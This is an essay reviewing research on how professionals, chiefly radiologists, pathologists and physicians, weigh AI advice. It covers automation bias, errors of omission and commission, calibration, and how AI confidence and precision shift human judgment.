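The evidence from other professions is thinner. The national security professionals studied by Logg and colleagues gave advice little weight, whether it was labeled as coming from an algorithm or from people. Marques Mourato and Boidot (2026), in *Probabilistic modeling of JAS behavior*, studied military sonar analysts who classified images as mines or non-mines with advice from two people and an AI. The results therefore concern how advice changes a choice, not how far it moves an estimate.

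*Comparables XAI* (2026) includes interviews with five real estate professionals about an AI that explains its valuations by comparing similar properties. All five were willing to try such tools, but one distrusted the hypothetical properties that the AI used as steps in its comparisons because they had no actual sale prices. Another said that adjusting for differences between properties sometimes requires subjective judgment. These concerns might lead valuers to discount the AI's figure, but the interviews didn't measure how far they would move toward it.

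The medical results may not carry over to such work, because the right weight depends on what information the professional has that the AI lacks. The GPs had almost no extra information about their imaginary patients. A valuer who has walked through a house may know a lot about its condition, and should then give an equally accurate AI less weight than the GPs should have given QCancer.

### Experience and the weight on AI

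More experienced pathologists relied less on the AI. Rosbach and colleagues divided experience into four bands, from under five years to over fifteen, and reliance fell by 0.06 with each band. The difference between the least and most experienced was about 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, although only two participants were in the lowest band. Part of this difference may reflect greater consistency among experienced pathologists, which also lowers the normalised measure. Rosbach and colleagues also cite a 2005 study by Dreiseitl and Binder in which less experienced physicians more often revised their diagnoses when a computer disagreed.

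However, experts don't always give advice little weight. The GPs, who had an average of 14 years of experience, shifted their estimates further toward the advice than the mostly non-expert participants in earlier advice experiments did.

Experience with a particular AI system may even increase experts' agreement with it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI that flags blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged at first, but only 12% by the second year. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped checking it as carefully. Patient mortality did not change, but it is too indirect a measure to show which explanation is correct.

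Whether a lower weight improves accuracy depends on the AI. Suppose an AI's typical error is 5 on half of the images and 20 on the other half. Each expert's typical error is 10 on all of the images, and the expert's errors are independent of the AI's. The table compares three experts who use this AI.

| Expert | Weight on accurate AI estimates | Weight on inaccurate AI estimates | Error when AI is accurate | Error when AI is inaccurate | Overall error |
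|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5.6 | 11.2 | 8.8 |
| Sceptical | 0.3 | 0.3 | 7.2 | 9.2 | 8.3 |
| Discerning | 0.7 | 0.3 | 4.6 | 9.2 | 7.3 |

The sceptical expert does slightly better overall than the trusting one, but can't tell good advice from bad. If the AI were as accurate on every image as it is on the first half, the sceptical expert would do worse than the trusting one. In an experiment that used only inaccurate AI estimates, the sceptical and discerning experts would look identical. The average weight is also misleading, because it is 0.5 for both the trusting and discerning experts.

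In a mammography experiment, wrong AI output misled even highly experienced radiologists, though less than it misled novices, according to Inside Precision Medicine. The experienced radiologists may have been misled less because they recognised the AI's mistakes more often, or because they gave its output less weight in general. To distinguish these explanations, researchers have to compare how much weight the same people give to accurate and inaccurate advice.

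Rosbach and colleagues found that pathologists gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than their own first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. The difference may show that the pathologists were very discerning, but a second look at the images could also produce it. In many of the cases where the AI was closer, the pathologist's first estimate happened to be unusually bad. A fresh reading would tend to be better, and therefore closer to the AI's estimate, even without advice. Sorting the images by the AI's own error, without using the pathologist's first estimate, would avoid this selection bias, but measuring the AI's influence would still require a control group that worked without it.

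Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, guarded against a similar problem when he asked which of the 227 radiologists gained most from the AI. An unusually bad unaided reading makes a radiologist look both less skilled and more helped by the AI. So for each case, he measured the radiologist's skill from their unaided readings of all the other cases.

Across 15 diagnostic tasks, radiologists' average accuracy was 90.1% without the AI and 90.6% with it. Among radiologists whose confidence matched their accuracy equally well, the less accurate ones gained more, as expected, because they had more errors to correct. Among equally accurate radiologists, those whose average confidence was closer to their accuracy gained more, by about half a percentage point for each standard deviation. This difference is as large as the average gain from the AI, but it was not statistically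 significant in several of Martin's alternative analyses. If this result holds up, knowing how often they are right may help experts decide when to follow an AI, whereas a general reluctance to use its advice does not.

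## Why experts miss wrong AI estimates

An expert can give an AI about the right weight on average and still fail to notice when a particular output is wrong. Psychologists use the term automation bias for errors people make because they accept a machine's wrong output or miss something the machine failed to flag. A radiologist makes an error of commission by reporting a tumour because software marked a harmless shadow, and an error of omission by overlooking a real tumour because the software left it unmarked.

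A single wrong estimate can lead an expert both to accept an error and to miss a warning that the program should have given. For example, if a program puts a patient's cancer risk at 2% when the evidence justifies 20%, a doctor who relies on that estimate and sends the patient home has made both mistakes.

### Counting the same errors in three ways

Reported rates of automation bias vary widely, partly because researchers use different denominators. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin disease. They first answered alone, then could change their answers after seeing a language model's answers and excerpts from medical texts it cited. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

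The model was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. In 48 of those 92, the physician's first answer was right, and in 17 of the 48 the physician gave it up. Those 17 errors produce three rates:

| Errors divided by | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All decisions | 17 / 736 | 2% |
| Decisions where the AI was wrong | 17 / 92 | 18% |
| Decisions where the AI was wrong and the physician's first answer was right | 17 / 48 | 35% |

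A hospital that wants to know how many patients the AI's errors will affect needs a figure like the 2%. The 35% is a better measure of how well physicians resist wrong advice, because it includes only cases where they started with the right answer. The 2% depends heavily on how often the AI errs. If the model had been wrong in half of the decisions instead of one in eight, and physicians had reacted the same way, the 2% would have been 9%.

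Older estimates are hard to compare because they measure different things. Rosbach and colleagues cite a 2012 review by Goddard and colleagues, which estimated that people switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 6% to 11% of decisions. They also cite a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, in which wrong output from decision-support software made a wrong clinical judgment 26% more likely. If that is a relative increase, it would raise an error rate of 30% to about 38%.

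Some researchers don't ask experts for their own judgment before showing them the AI's. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a study of radiology residents, counted any answer that matched the AI's wrong suggestion as automation bias. Some residents would probably have made the same mistake without the AI, so this method counts too many errors as automation bias.

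### Wrong and missing marks on medical images

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. Each suggestion was a BI-RADS category, a standard grade for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the other 40, 12 were deliberately wrong.

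| Radiologists | Correct grades after right suggestions | Correct grades after wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

These gaps probably overstate the harm. As Diagnostic Imaging notes, the researchers did not compare these results with how the radiologists read without AI. If very experienced radiologists would have graded 65% of the mammograms correctly without AI, for example, the wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by about 20 percentage points and the right ones accounted for the rest of the gap.

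*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* does include this baseline. Nine readers looked at 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI reported an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers gave the lowest rating of suspicion in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. Nine readers are too few to establish that experience protects completely, but the results match the mammography experiment's finding that novices are easier to mislead.

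Both experiments mainly tested errors of commission. *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) examined errors of omission. Twenty British screening readers judged 60 cases using an early program that marked suspicious areas on mammograms but made no diagnosis. Thirty of the cases were cancers, and the researchers had chosen cases so that the program missed 20 of them. Nineteen other readers later judged the same cases without the program.

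| What the program marked | Cancers recalled without the program | Cancers recalled with the program |
|---|---|---|
| The cancer | 90% | 81% |
| Only other areas | 66% | 53% |
| Nothing | 46% | 21% |

Readers with the program recalled fewer than half as many of the completely unmarked cancers as readers without it. But the researchers did not randomly assign readers to the two groups, and those with the program also recalled somewhat fewer of the correctly marked cancers and fewer healthy women. Neither difference was statistically significant, but they suggest that the group with the program may have been less inclined to recall anyone. This could account for part of the 25-point gap on unmarked cancers.

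In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from England's breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases alone and then again six weeks later with a current commercial AI. The median share of cancers they recalled, among the 14 that the AI missed, fell from 71% when reading alone to 39% with the AI.

The readers also did better with the AI on 14 healthy cases where it had wrongly marked something, correctly clearing 39% of them, compared with 21% without it. If readers simply obeyed the AI, those marks should have caused more false alarms. The AI gave each mark a suspicion score from 0 to 100, and low scores may have reassured the readers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a healthy case with marks scored at 35 and 10, where six of the ten readers wrongly marked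 something for recall without the AI but only two did with it. Alternatively, the readers may have become less willing to recall anyone the second time, which would also explain some of the missed cancers. A second unaided reading would have helped to separate these explanations.

### When the best readers lose most

Average results can hide harm to particular readers. In an earlier trial, 50 professionals read 180 mammograms, including 60 cancers, with and without the program that Alberdi and colleagues studied, and the trial found no significant average effect. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, reanalysed the data by the difficulty of each cancer and the skill of each reader. They measured each reader's skill without the program, as the share of cancers the reader recalled minus the share of healthy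 women the reader recalled.

When they used the program, the 44 less skilled readers recalled 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers, but the six most skilled readers recalled 14.5 points fewer of the 15 difficult ones, a drop from about 40% to 26%.

Some of that drop may be due to chance. The researchers identified the best readers by their unaided results, which partly reflect luck, and the other 44 readers recalled only 29% of the same difficult cancers. If the six had mainly been lucky, they would have fallen back towards 29% on another reading even without the program. Povyakalo and colleagues doubt that this had much influence, because a reader's skill score was not significantly correlated with the share of cancers they recalled. But the *p*-value was 0.08, so a real correlation remains quite possible. The researchers also chose the boundaries between the groups after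 seeing the results, and describe the analysis as exploratory.

Even so, skilled readers would plausibly lose more accuracy on difficult cases, because the program missing a cancer doesn't change the result for a reader who would have missed it anyway.

### Language models with planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial held in Pakistan in 2025. Forty-four physicians had completed 20 hours of training in how language models work and how to evaluate their output. They then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. Half received the model's original recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

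Physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those with flawed advice, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Their leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the group with flawed advice. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*, about 70% of the physicians chose to consult ChatGPT.

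Since only half of the cases contained errors, the effect in those cases was probably about twice the average, or 28 points. But the trial doesn't show how much of this was automation bias, because the comparison group received correct advice instead of no advice. For example, if physicians would score 70% on a case without advice, 90% with correct advice and 62% with wrong advice, the two groups would differ by 28 points. Only 8 of those points would be harm from the wrong advice, and the other 20 would be the benefit of correct advice, which the group given wrong advice didn't get.

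Other experiments find harm compared with working alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that incorrect AI recommendations reduced accuracy significantly below baseline in a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals. Systematically biased AI recommendations also made clinicians less accurate in a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026). Physicians in the trial in Pakistan were still susceptible to wrong advice after 20 hours of training, although the trial had no untrained group to show whether training helped.

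### Looking less, or looking and dismissing

Alberdi and colleagues suggest two ways a missing mark could lead a reader to miss a cancer. The reader may search less carefully and never see the abnormality. Or they may see it, feel unsure, and take the missing mark as reassurance that it is harmless.

Eye tracking can help distinguish these explanations. In the experiment by Taib and colleagues, when the AI had missed a cancer, readers fixated on it 0.44 times per second, compared with 0.47 without the AI. Pesapane concludes in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that "the visual search itself contracted". But over a 25-second reading, the difference is less than one fixation. Unless the missing fixations were the ones readers needed to detect the cancers, this seems unlikely to explain a 32-point fall in sensitivity by itself, so reassurance probably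 played a part too.

Searching less isn't always harmful. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* describes another eye-tracking experiment, with 150 mammography examinations, in which radiologists were more accurate with AI. *Sharper screening*, on the same experiment, reports that their gaze also covered less of the breast. Looking where the AI points saves radiologists from searching the wrong places, but it also leads them to miss a cancer when the AI points elsewhere. Neither experiment isolates reduced search as a cause, which would require controlling where people look while keeping the AI's output the same.

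### The cost of checking and the rarity of errors

Checking an AI takes time, and most checks find nothing. If an AI is wrong in one case out of 50 and a thorough check takes three minutes, an expert spends two and a half hours on checks for every error they find. If the AI improves to one error in 500, the figure rises to 25 hours. Checking may still be worthwhile when a mistake could be fatal, but a radiologist with a long list of patients will be tempted to check less. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that people defer more to an AI when its output is harder to verify.

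Experts may also miss a larger share of an AI's errors when those errors are rare. In Diagnostic Imaging (2025), Jeremy Wolfe, a professor of ophthalmology and radiology at Harvard Medical School, describes a well-known effect in visual search in which people miss a larger share of cancers when cancer is less common. The same may happen when experts check an AI, because they are also searching for something rare. None of the experiments on wrong AI output described here tested this by varying how often the AI was wrong while keeping the cases the same.

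People can also fail to notice that errors have become common. In the study by Alberdi and colleagues, the readers who used the program knew it from an earlier trial, in which it had missed about 30% of cancers. In the new set it missed two thirds. Of the ten readers who later completed a questionnaire, four thought it had missed the same proportion as before, and five found its marks more useful. Readers had been fairly sensible to expect an unmarked case to be healthy, because in the earlier trial only one or two of the unmarked cases in each set of 60 were cancers, while six to eleven were healthy. In the new set, a third of the unmarked cases were cancers.

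### Persuasive explanations

A language model's reasons for a wrong answer can sound as good as its reasons for a right one. Chanda and colleagues asked physicians whether each text the model cited supported its answer. When the model was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians who found no supporting citation kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases. Those who thought at least one citation supported the model's answer kept their own in 8 of 23.

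The difference is striking, but it doesn't prove that the citations changed physicians' minds. Physicians rated the texts after seeing the model's answer, so those who already found the answer convincing may have been more inclined to see support for it. The researchers acknowledge that they did not experimentally vary citation quality.

In an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, adding visual explanations did not eliminate the harm from biased recommendations, so explanations are not a reliable way to expose errors. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's department of biomedical informatics, describes research in which physicians deferred especially strongly to language-model explanations that they saw before forming their own judgment. This suggests that an explanation does more harm when the expert has not yet formed a view to compare it with.

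### Cases that are hard for both

The same cases tend to be hard for people and machines, so experts would misjudge many of the cases the AI gets wrong even if they never saw its output. In the reanalysis by Povyakalo and colleagues, the program correctly marked 37 of the 45 cancers that readers found easier, but only 4 of the 15 they found difficult.

The unaided readers in the study by Alberdi and colleagues isolate this effect, because the program can't have influenced them. They missed 54% of the cancers that the program left unmarked, compared with 79% for readers who used it. So even if automation bias caused the whole difference between the groups, about two thirds of the misses with the program would have happened anyway. The proportion is the same without six cancers that may have been impossible to see on a mammogram, when the figures are 46% and 67%.

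If an AI fails mainly on cases that people also find hard, its users will miss many of its errors even if they think independently. This correlation between human and AI errors also lowers the value of combining their estimates. A human check catches the most errors when the AI fails on cases that people find easy.

### More cancers found despite induced errors

The largest randomised trial of AI in breast screening, reported by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, found a benefit. It assigned 105,934 Swedish women either to screening with AI support or to the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, the AI determined whether one or two radiologists read each case and helped them detect cancers.

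| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The detection rates come from an earlier report on the same trial. Sánchez (2026) summarises that report in *Augmentation or erosion?* and also gives a 44% reduction in reading workload. The difference in cancers diagnosed between screenings was not statistically significant. It was also much smaller than the increase in cancers found at screening, so most of the additional cancers would probably not have caused symptoms before the next screening, and some might never have caused any. Sánchez points out that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer.

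The trial compared two ways of organising screening, so it can't show how many cancers radiologists missed because the AI had missed them. But its results are compatible with a strong automation bias. Suppose an AI marks 90% of cancers and misses 10%. Using it raises the share of marked cancers that radiologists find from 78% to 87%, but lowers the share of unmarked cancers they find from 40% to 20%. The table applies these rates to 1,000 cancers, and to a test set where the AI misses two thirds of the cancers, as in the study by Alberdi and colleagues.

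| | AI misses 10% of cancers | AI misses two thirds of cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Found without AI | 742 | 527 |
| Found with AI | 803 | 423 |

The radiologists react to the AI in the same way in both columns. In the first, the AI leads them to find 81 more of the marked cancers and 20 fewer of the unmarked ones, for a net gain of 61. In the second, the losses outweigh the gains. Experiments with many planted errors can therefore measure how people respond to a wrong output, but their overall accuracy figures are weak evidence of whether an AI helps in practice. Their estimate of that response may also be too high or too low, because rare errors may be harder to notice than frequent ones, and planted errors may be more or less obvious than real ones.

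With these invented rates, the AI helps overall if it misses fewer than about 31% of the cancers. Older programs may have been too close to such a limit. The program that Povyakalo and colleagues studied missed a quarter of the cancers in its trial and made no significant difference on average. Pesapane notes that such programs spread widely in the United States before studies of hundreds of thousands of women failed to find the expected benefit.

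More recent results are better, but they vary between programmes. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, includes a Korean study in which a single radiologist reads each mammogram. Radiologists found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.01 without it, about half the absolute gain in the Swedish trial. Even when AI increases total detection, radiologists can miss cancers they would have found without it. In the example, this happens to 20 women, who are not helped by the 81 additional cancers found in others.

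## How AI advice changes confidence

An expert's confidence often determines what they do next. A pathologist who is 95% sure of a diagnosis signs the report, while one who is 60% sure may order another test or ask a colleague. AI advice that changes the pathologist's confidence can therefore affect a patient's care even when it doesn't change the diagnosis.

A pathologist who thinks a slide shows a tumour may become surer because the AI reports one too. They may also adopt the AI's stated confidence, so that a display of "80%" makes them feel about 80% sure. A pathologist who was about to report that they couldn't tell may feel able to answer merely because the AI has given an answer. These effects are easy to confuse because each can raise confidence by the same amount, but they are not equally justified.

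### Calibration

Calibration is how closely a person's stated confidence matches how often they are right. Suppose a pathologist makes 100 diagnoses, 60 with 60% confidence and 40 with 90% confidence. The pathologist is right in 36 of the first group, or 60%, so there is no gap between confidence and accuracy. In the second group, the pathologist is right in only 28, or 70%, a gap of 20 percentage points. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of cases in each group, which here is (60 × 0 + 40 × 20) / 100 = 8 percentage points.

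Well-calibrated confidence ratings can still be useless for deciding which diagnoses to check. This pathologist was right in 64 of the 100 cases, so claiming 64% confidence every time would have given a calibration error of zero without separating the right diagnoses from the wrong ones. To be useful for that decision, confidence has to be higher when the answer is right than when it is wrong, which researchers call discrimination. They often measure it as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

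### When the AI agrees

An expert often has good reason to be more confident when an AI agrees with them. Suppose a pathologist correctly judges whether a slide shows a tumour in 70 of 100 cases, an AI does so in 80, and their errors are independent. Both are right in 56 cases and both are wrong in 6, so when they agree, they are right in 56 of 62 cases. The pathologist should then be about 90% confident, which is more than either judgement would justify alone.

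Shared errors weaken this argument. If the AI's 20 errors all fall among the 30 cases that the pathologist gets wrong, the two agree in 90 cases and are right in 70 of them, or 78%. A pathologist who assumes that the errors are independent will be 90% sure of these answers, which is 12 points too confident.

### Taking over the AI's confidence

In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether people's confidence in their own judgment moves toward the confidence an AI displays. They recruited 270 people online to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year from eight facts, such as age, occupation and years of education. Participants judged 40 cases alone, then 40 with an AI, then another 40 alone, and rated their confidence from 51% to 100%. The AI was right in 32 of its 40 cases (80%), which almost matched its average displayed confidence of 80.4%.

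In the middle stage, participants gave their own prediction and confidence before they saw the AI's for that case, so any influence on these ratings came from the AI's confidence in earlier cases. Participants' average confidence was 0.42 standard deviations closer to the AI's in this stage than in the first. In the last stage, without the AI, it was still 0.30 standard deviations closer than in the first. Among the half of participants who learned after each case whether they had been right, the difference between the first and last stages was not significant, so feedback seems to weaken the effect.

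On their own, participants were right in only 64% of cases, and their accuracy did not change noticeably between stages. In the middle stage, 201 of the 270 were already overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving closer to the AI's confidence worsened their calibration. For the 25 who were overconfident and more confident than the AI, moving closer improved it.

The experiment had no group that completed all three stages without an AI. Most participants were less confident than the AI, so if practice alone had made them surer, their confidence would also have moved toward the AI's average of 80%. Li and colleagues reply that some participants who started above the AI's level became less confident. But people who give unusually high ratings in one stage tend to give lower ones in the next, even without an AI. A better test would be to show one group an AI with an average confidence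 of 65% and another group an AI with an average of 95%.

If people's confidence does move toward an AI's, there may be more than one cause. *Normative and Informational Confidence Matching*, by Friedemann, Bang and Yeung, distinguishes two possible reasons why people's confidence converges when they work with others. With an AI, the informational reason would be that people take its confidence as a sign that the questions are easier than they seem. The normative reason would be that people adopt the level of confidence they think is expected.

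Becoming more confident in their own judgment can also lead people to reject good advice. Among participants who had the AI as an advisor, those with worse calibration more often kept a wrong answer when the AI was right. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) found a similar pattern in *Knowing About Knowing*, in which 249 people solved logic problems with AI advice. Those who overestimated their own performance relied on the AI too little. An AI that displays high confidence could therefore make its users less willing to follow it, although neither result shows that overconfidence caused the rejections.

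The 90 participants who had the AI as an advisor also rated their confidence in a final answer after seeing its prediction. The average gap between their confidence and the AI's shrank from 7.9 points for first answers to 3.0 for final ones. This closer match was probably more justified, even though it looks like stronger copying. Participants' first answers matched the AI's in about 69% of cases. If they were right 64% of the time and the AI 80%, both must have been right in about 56.5% of cases and both wrong in 12.5%, so the shared answers were right about 82% of the time. Confidence of 80% was therefore about right for answers the AI had confirmed, although it was far too high for participants' unaided answers.

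These averages don't show whether people follow the AI's confidence from case to case. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who received AI advice without an explanation rated their confidence in their decisions at 5.88 out of 7 when the AI's certainty was high and 5.68 when it was low. Seeing the AI's confidence may change what people do more than it changes how sure they feel. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020), people followed an AI's predictions significantly more often when they could see that its confidence was above 80%.

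### Confidence in a chatbot's answer

Chatbots usually express confidence in words, if at all. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) studied how well people can judge a model's answers from its explanations. Each of the 301 participants saw 40 questions with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the probability that the model assigned to its answer, which users normally don't see.

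The models' probabilities distinguished right from wrong answers fairly well, with discrimination scores of 0.75 to 0.78. Participants who read the models' normal explanations scored about 0.59 to 0.60, only slightly better than guessing. They also had much larger calibration errors than the models, and on multiple-choice questions this was mainly because they overestimated the models' accuracy.

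Some of this overestimation may come from the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues chose them to cover the models' confidence levels roughly evenly, which meant including many that were hard for the models. GPT-3.5 was right on only 55% of its questions and PaLM2 on 50%. Someone who expected the models to perform as they do on ordinary questions would have overestimated them for that reason alone. The choice of questions is less likely to explain why participants were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

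Longer explanations made people more confident but did not help them tell correct answers from incorrect ones (discrimination). Participants seem to have treated length as a sign of accuracy. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. The shortest versions gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure". Across the three models, participants scored 0.54 for discrimination with long explanations and 0.57 with the shortest versions, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

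Calibration and discrimination improved when the researchers considered only explanations whose wording matched the model's probability, such as "I am not sure" for an improbable answer. However, participants' own answers did not become more accurate. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but didn't know enough to find a better one. An expert might make more use of the same warning. People who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about a topic were not detectably better at judging the model's answers, but self-ratings are a poor proxy for professional training.

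Newer models make fewer mistakes, so people may overestimate them less. But asking a chatbot how confident it is, as a percentage, won't necessarily stop people from overestimating it. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) finds that the confidence models report depends more on how committed they are to an answer than on whether it is right. Misleading signals also hurt developers. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), a study of confidence indicators in chatbots, people lost more trust after a wrong answer marked as high-confidence than after a right answer marked as low-confidence.

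### Precise numbers

Precision alone can make an estimate seem confident. An estimate of 61.7% seems to come from a more exact method than "about 60%". The Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* describes two experiments on this by Oppenheimer and colleagues. In one, people judged strangers more confident when their answers to geography questions had more digits. In the other, players in a price-guessing game preferred advisors who suggested amounts like $63 to those who suggested $60.

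Precision also affects how far people adjust their estimates. In *How numeric advice precision affects advice taking*, Schultze (2020) found that 195 participants tended to give more weight to more precise advice, apparently because they thought it was better. In the five studies of *Precision of the anchor influences the amount of adjustment* (2008), people also adjusted less from a precise anchor than from a rounded one.

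A precise figure from a person may be a sign that they know the subject well, but software displays as many digits as its developers choose, however accurate it is. If an AI's typical error is 5 percentage points, rounding its estimates to the nearest 5 would raise that error only to about 5.2. The decimal in 61.7% therefore adds almost no information, but it could still make the pathologist trust the estimate more.

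Very precise numbers may sway experts less than amateurs. *The Too-Much-Precision Effect* reports five experiments with 1,320 experts and amateurs who negotiated over things such as houses, jewellery and cars. The more precise the opening offer, the more it influenced amateurs. Precision also increased an offer's influence on experts up to a point, but beyond that it reduced it, because experts took excessive precision as a sign of incompetence. Experts may not react the same way to software, since people are used to seeing it display decimals.

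Advice can be just as influential when it shows uncertainty. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) gave people forecasts with or without a confidence interval, a range likely to contain the true value. In all but one of their studies, people chose the advisor's forecast over their own at least slightly more often when it came with a range, though the difference was not always statistically significant. Developers could therefore show an AI's uncertainty without expecting users to ignore its estimates, but doing so may not make users rely on the AI less.

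### Answering instead of admitting ignorance

Most advice experiments require an answer, so they can't show whether advice makes people answer when they would otherwise have declined. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments, with 3,132 participants in total, that let people decline. Everyone received the same six questions about details in films, such as the colour of an animated turtle or the vehicle a character drives. The researchers chose questions that the AI model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong.

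Participants in the AI groups could request the AI's answer in the first four experiments and saw it automatically in the last. In the final three experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and received nothing for declining to answer.

| Experiment | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
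| 1a (314 people) | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b (310 people) | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 (812 people), no payments | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, payments | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 (843 people), no payments | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, payments | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 (853 people), no payments | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4, payments | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People almost stopped declining to answer when AI was available. Without payments, they answered correctly about a third as often as people without AI, so the AI must have led some of them to abandon correct answers they would have given on their own.

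Participants without payments seem to have copied the AI nearly every time. After the first experiment, the researchers used 18 stored answers from the model, three for each question. One answer said the turtle was green, which the researchers accepted as correct. Another said a team wore white uniforms with dark blue trim, where the accepted answer was "white". Someone who copied every answer would have scored about 6%, or 11% if the researchers also marked the uniform answer correct. The participants scored between 7% and 11%.

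Only the second experiment measured confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100. Average confidence rose from 29.6 without AI to 75.9 with it when there were no payments, and from 37.7 to 73.5 when there were. If we read the ratings as percentages, the average confidence of people without AI or payments nearly matched their accuracy, at 30% and 28%. People with AI and no payments were 76% confident on average but right only 10% of the time.

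Payments helped only partly. They reduced requests for the AI's answer by about half a question out of six in the second experiment and three quarters of a question in the third. Accuracy with AI rose by 5 to 7 percentage points in all three experiments that used payments, even when the AI's answer appeared automatically, so some people must have looked at the answer and rejected it. In the last two experiments, where a reminder of the payments accompanied every question, people with AI also declined to answer more often, but still far less often than people without AI.

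Under the payment rule, answering was worthwhile only if a person was more than 50% likely to be right. By that standard, people without AI also answered too often. In the second experiment, they would have lost an average of about 7 cents over the six questions under this rule, compared with 38 cents for people with AI.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people's reluctance to decline can't be sensible delegation because the AI was usually wrong, but participants didn't know that. When the researchers tried GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest question but often answered the others correctly, so it was reasonable to expect an AI to know something about films. The experiments show how much damage misplaced trust can do, and the effect of payments suggests that some people were not very careful. The experiments don't show how people would respond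 to an AI that is usually right.

These studies also can't establish that simply having an answer available raises confidence. Participants may have become surer because they thought the AI's answer was accurate. Researchers could test this by telling participants that the answer was a random guess, as they did with useless advice.

### Experts and an AI's stated confidence

Marcoccia and colleagues recruited ordinary online participants, as did Li and colleagues, so their results may not carry over to experts. A radiologist has more relevant knowledge than someone guessing the colour of a turtle, and often has an accepted way to decline to give an answer, such as recommending another scan. But many experts rarely find out quickly whether they were right. Li and colleagues' participants who received no feedback were in a similar position, and their confidence stayed closer to the AI's after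 the AI was removed. Calibration seems to matter for professionals too. In Martin's analysis, radiologists whose confidence better matched their accuracy gained more from AI, though this result was not robust.

An expert who has no further evidence about a case can reasonably adopt an AI's stated confidence if the AI is calibrated. If the AI is right in 80% of the cases where it displays 80%, the expert should be 80% sure of its answer. If it is right in only 60% of those cases, the expert should be 60% sure.

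An expert with independent evidence should usually end up more or less confident than the AI, rather than copying its confidence. In the earlier example with independent errors, the pathologist was right 70% of the time and the AI 80%. When they agree, the pathologist should be 90% sure of the answer, rather than 80%. They disagree in 38 of every 100 cases, and the AI is right in 24 of those, so the pathologist should then be only 63% sure of the AI's answer.

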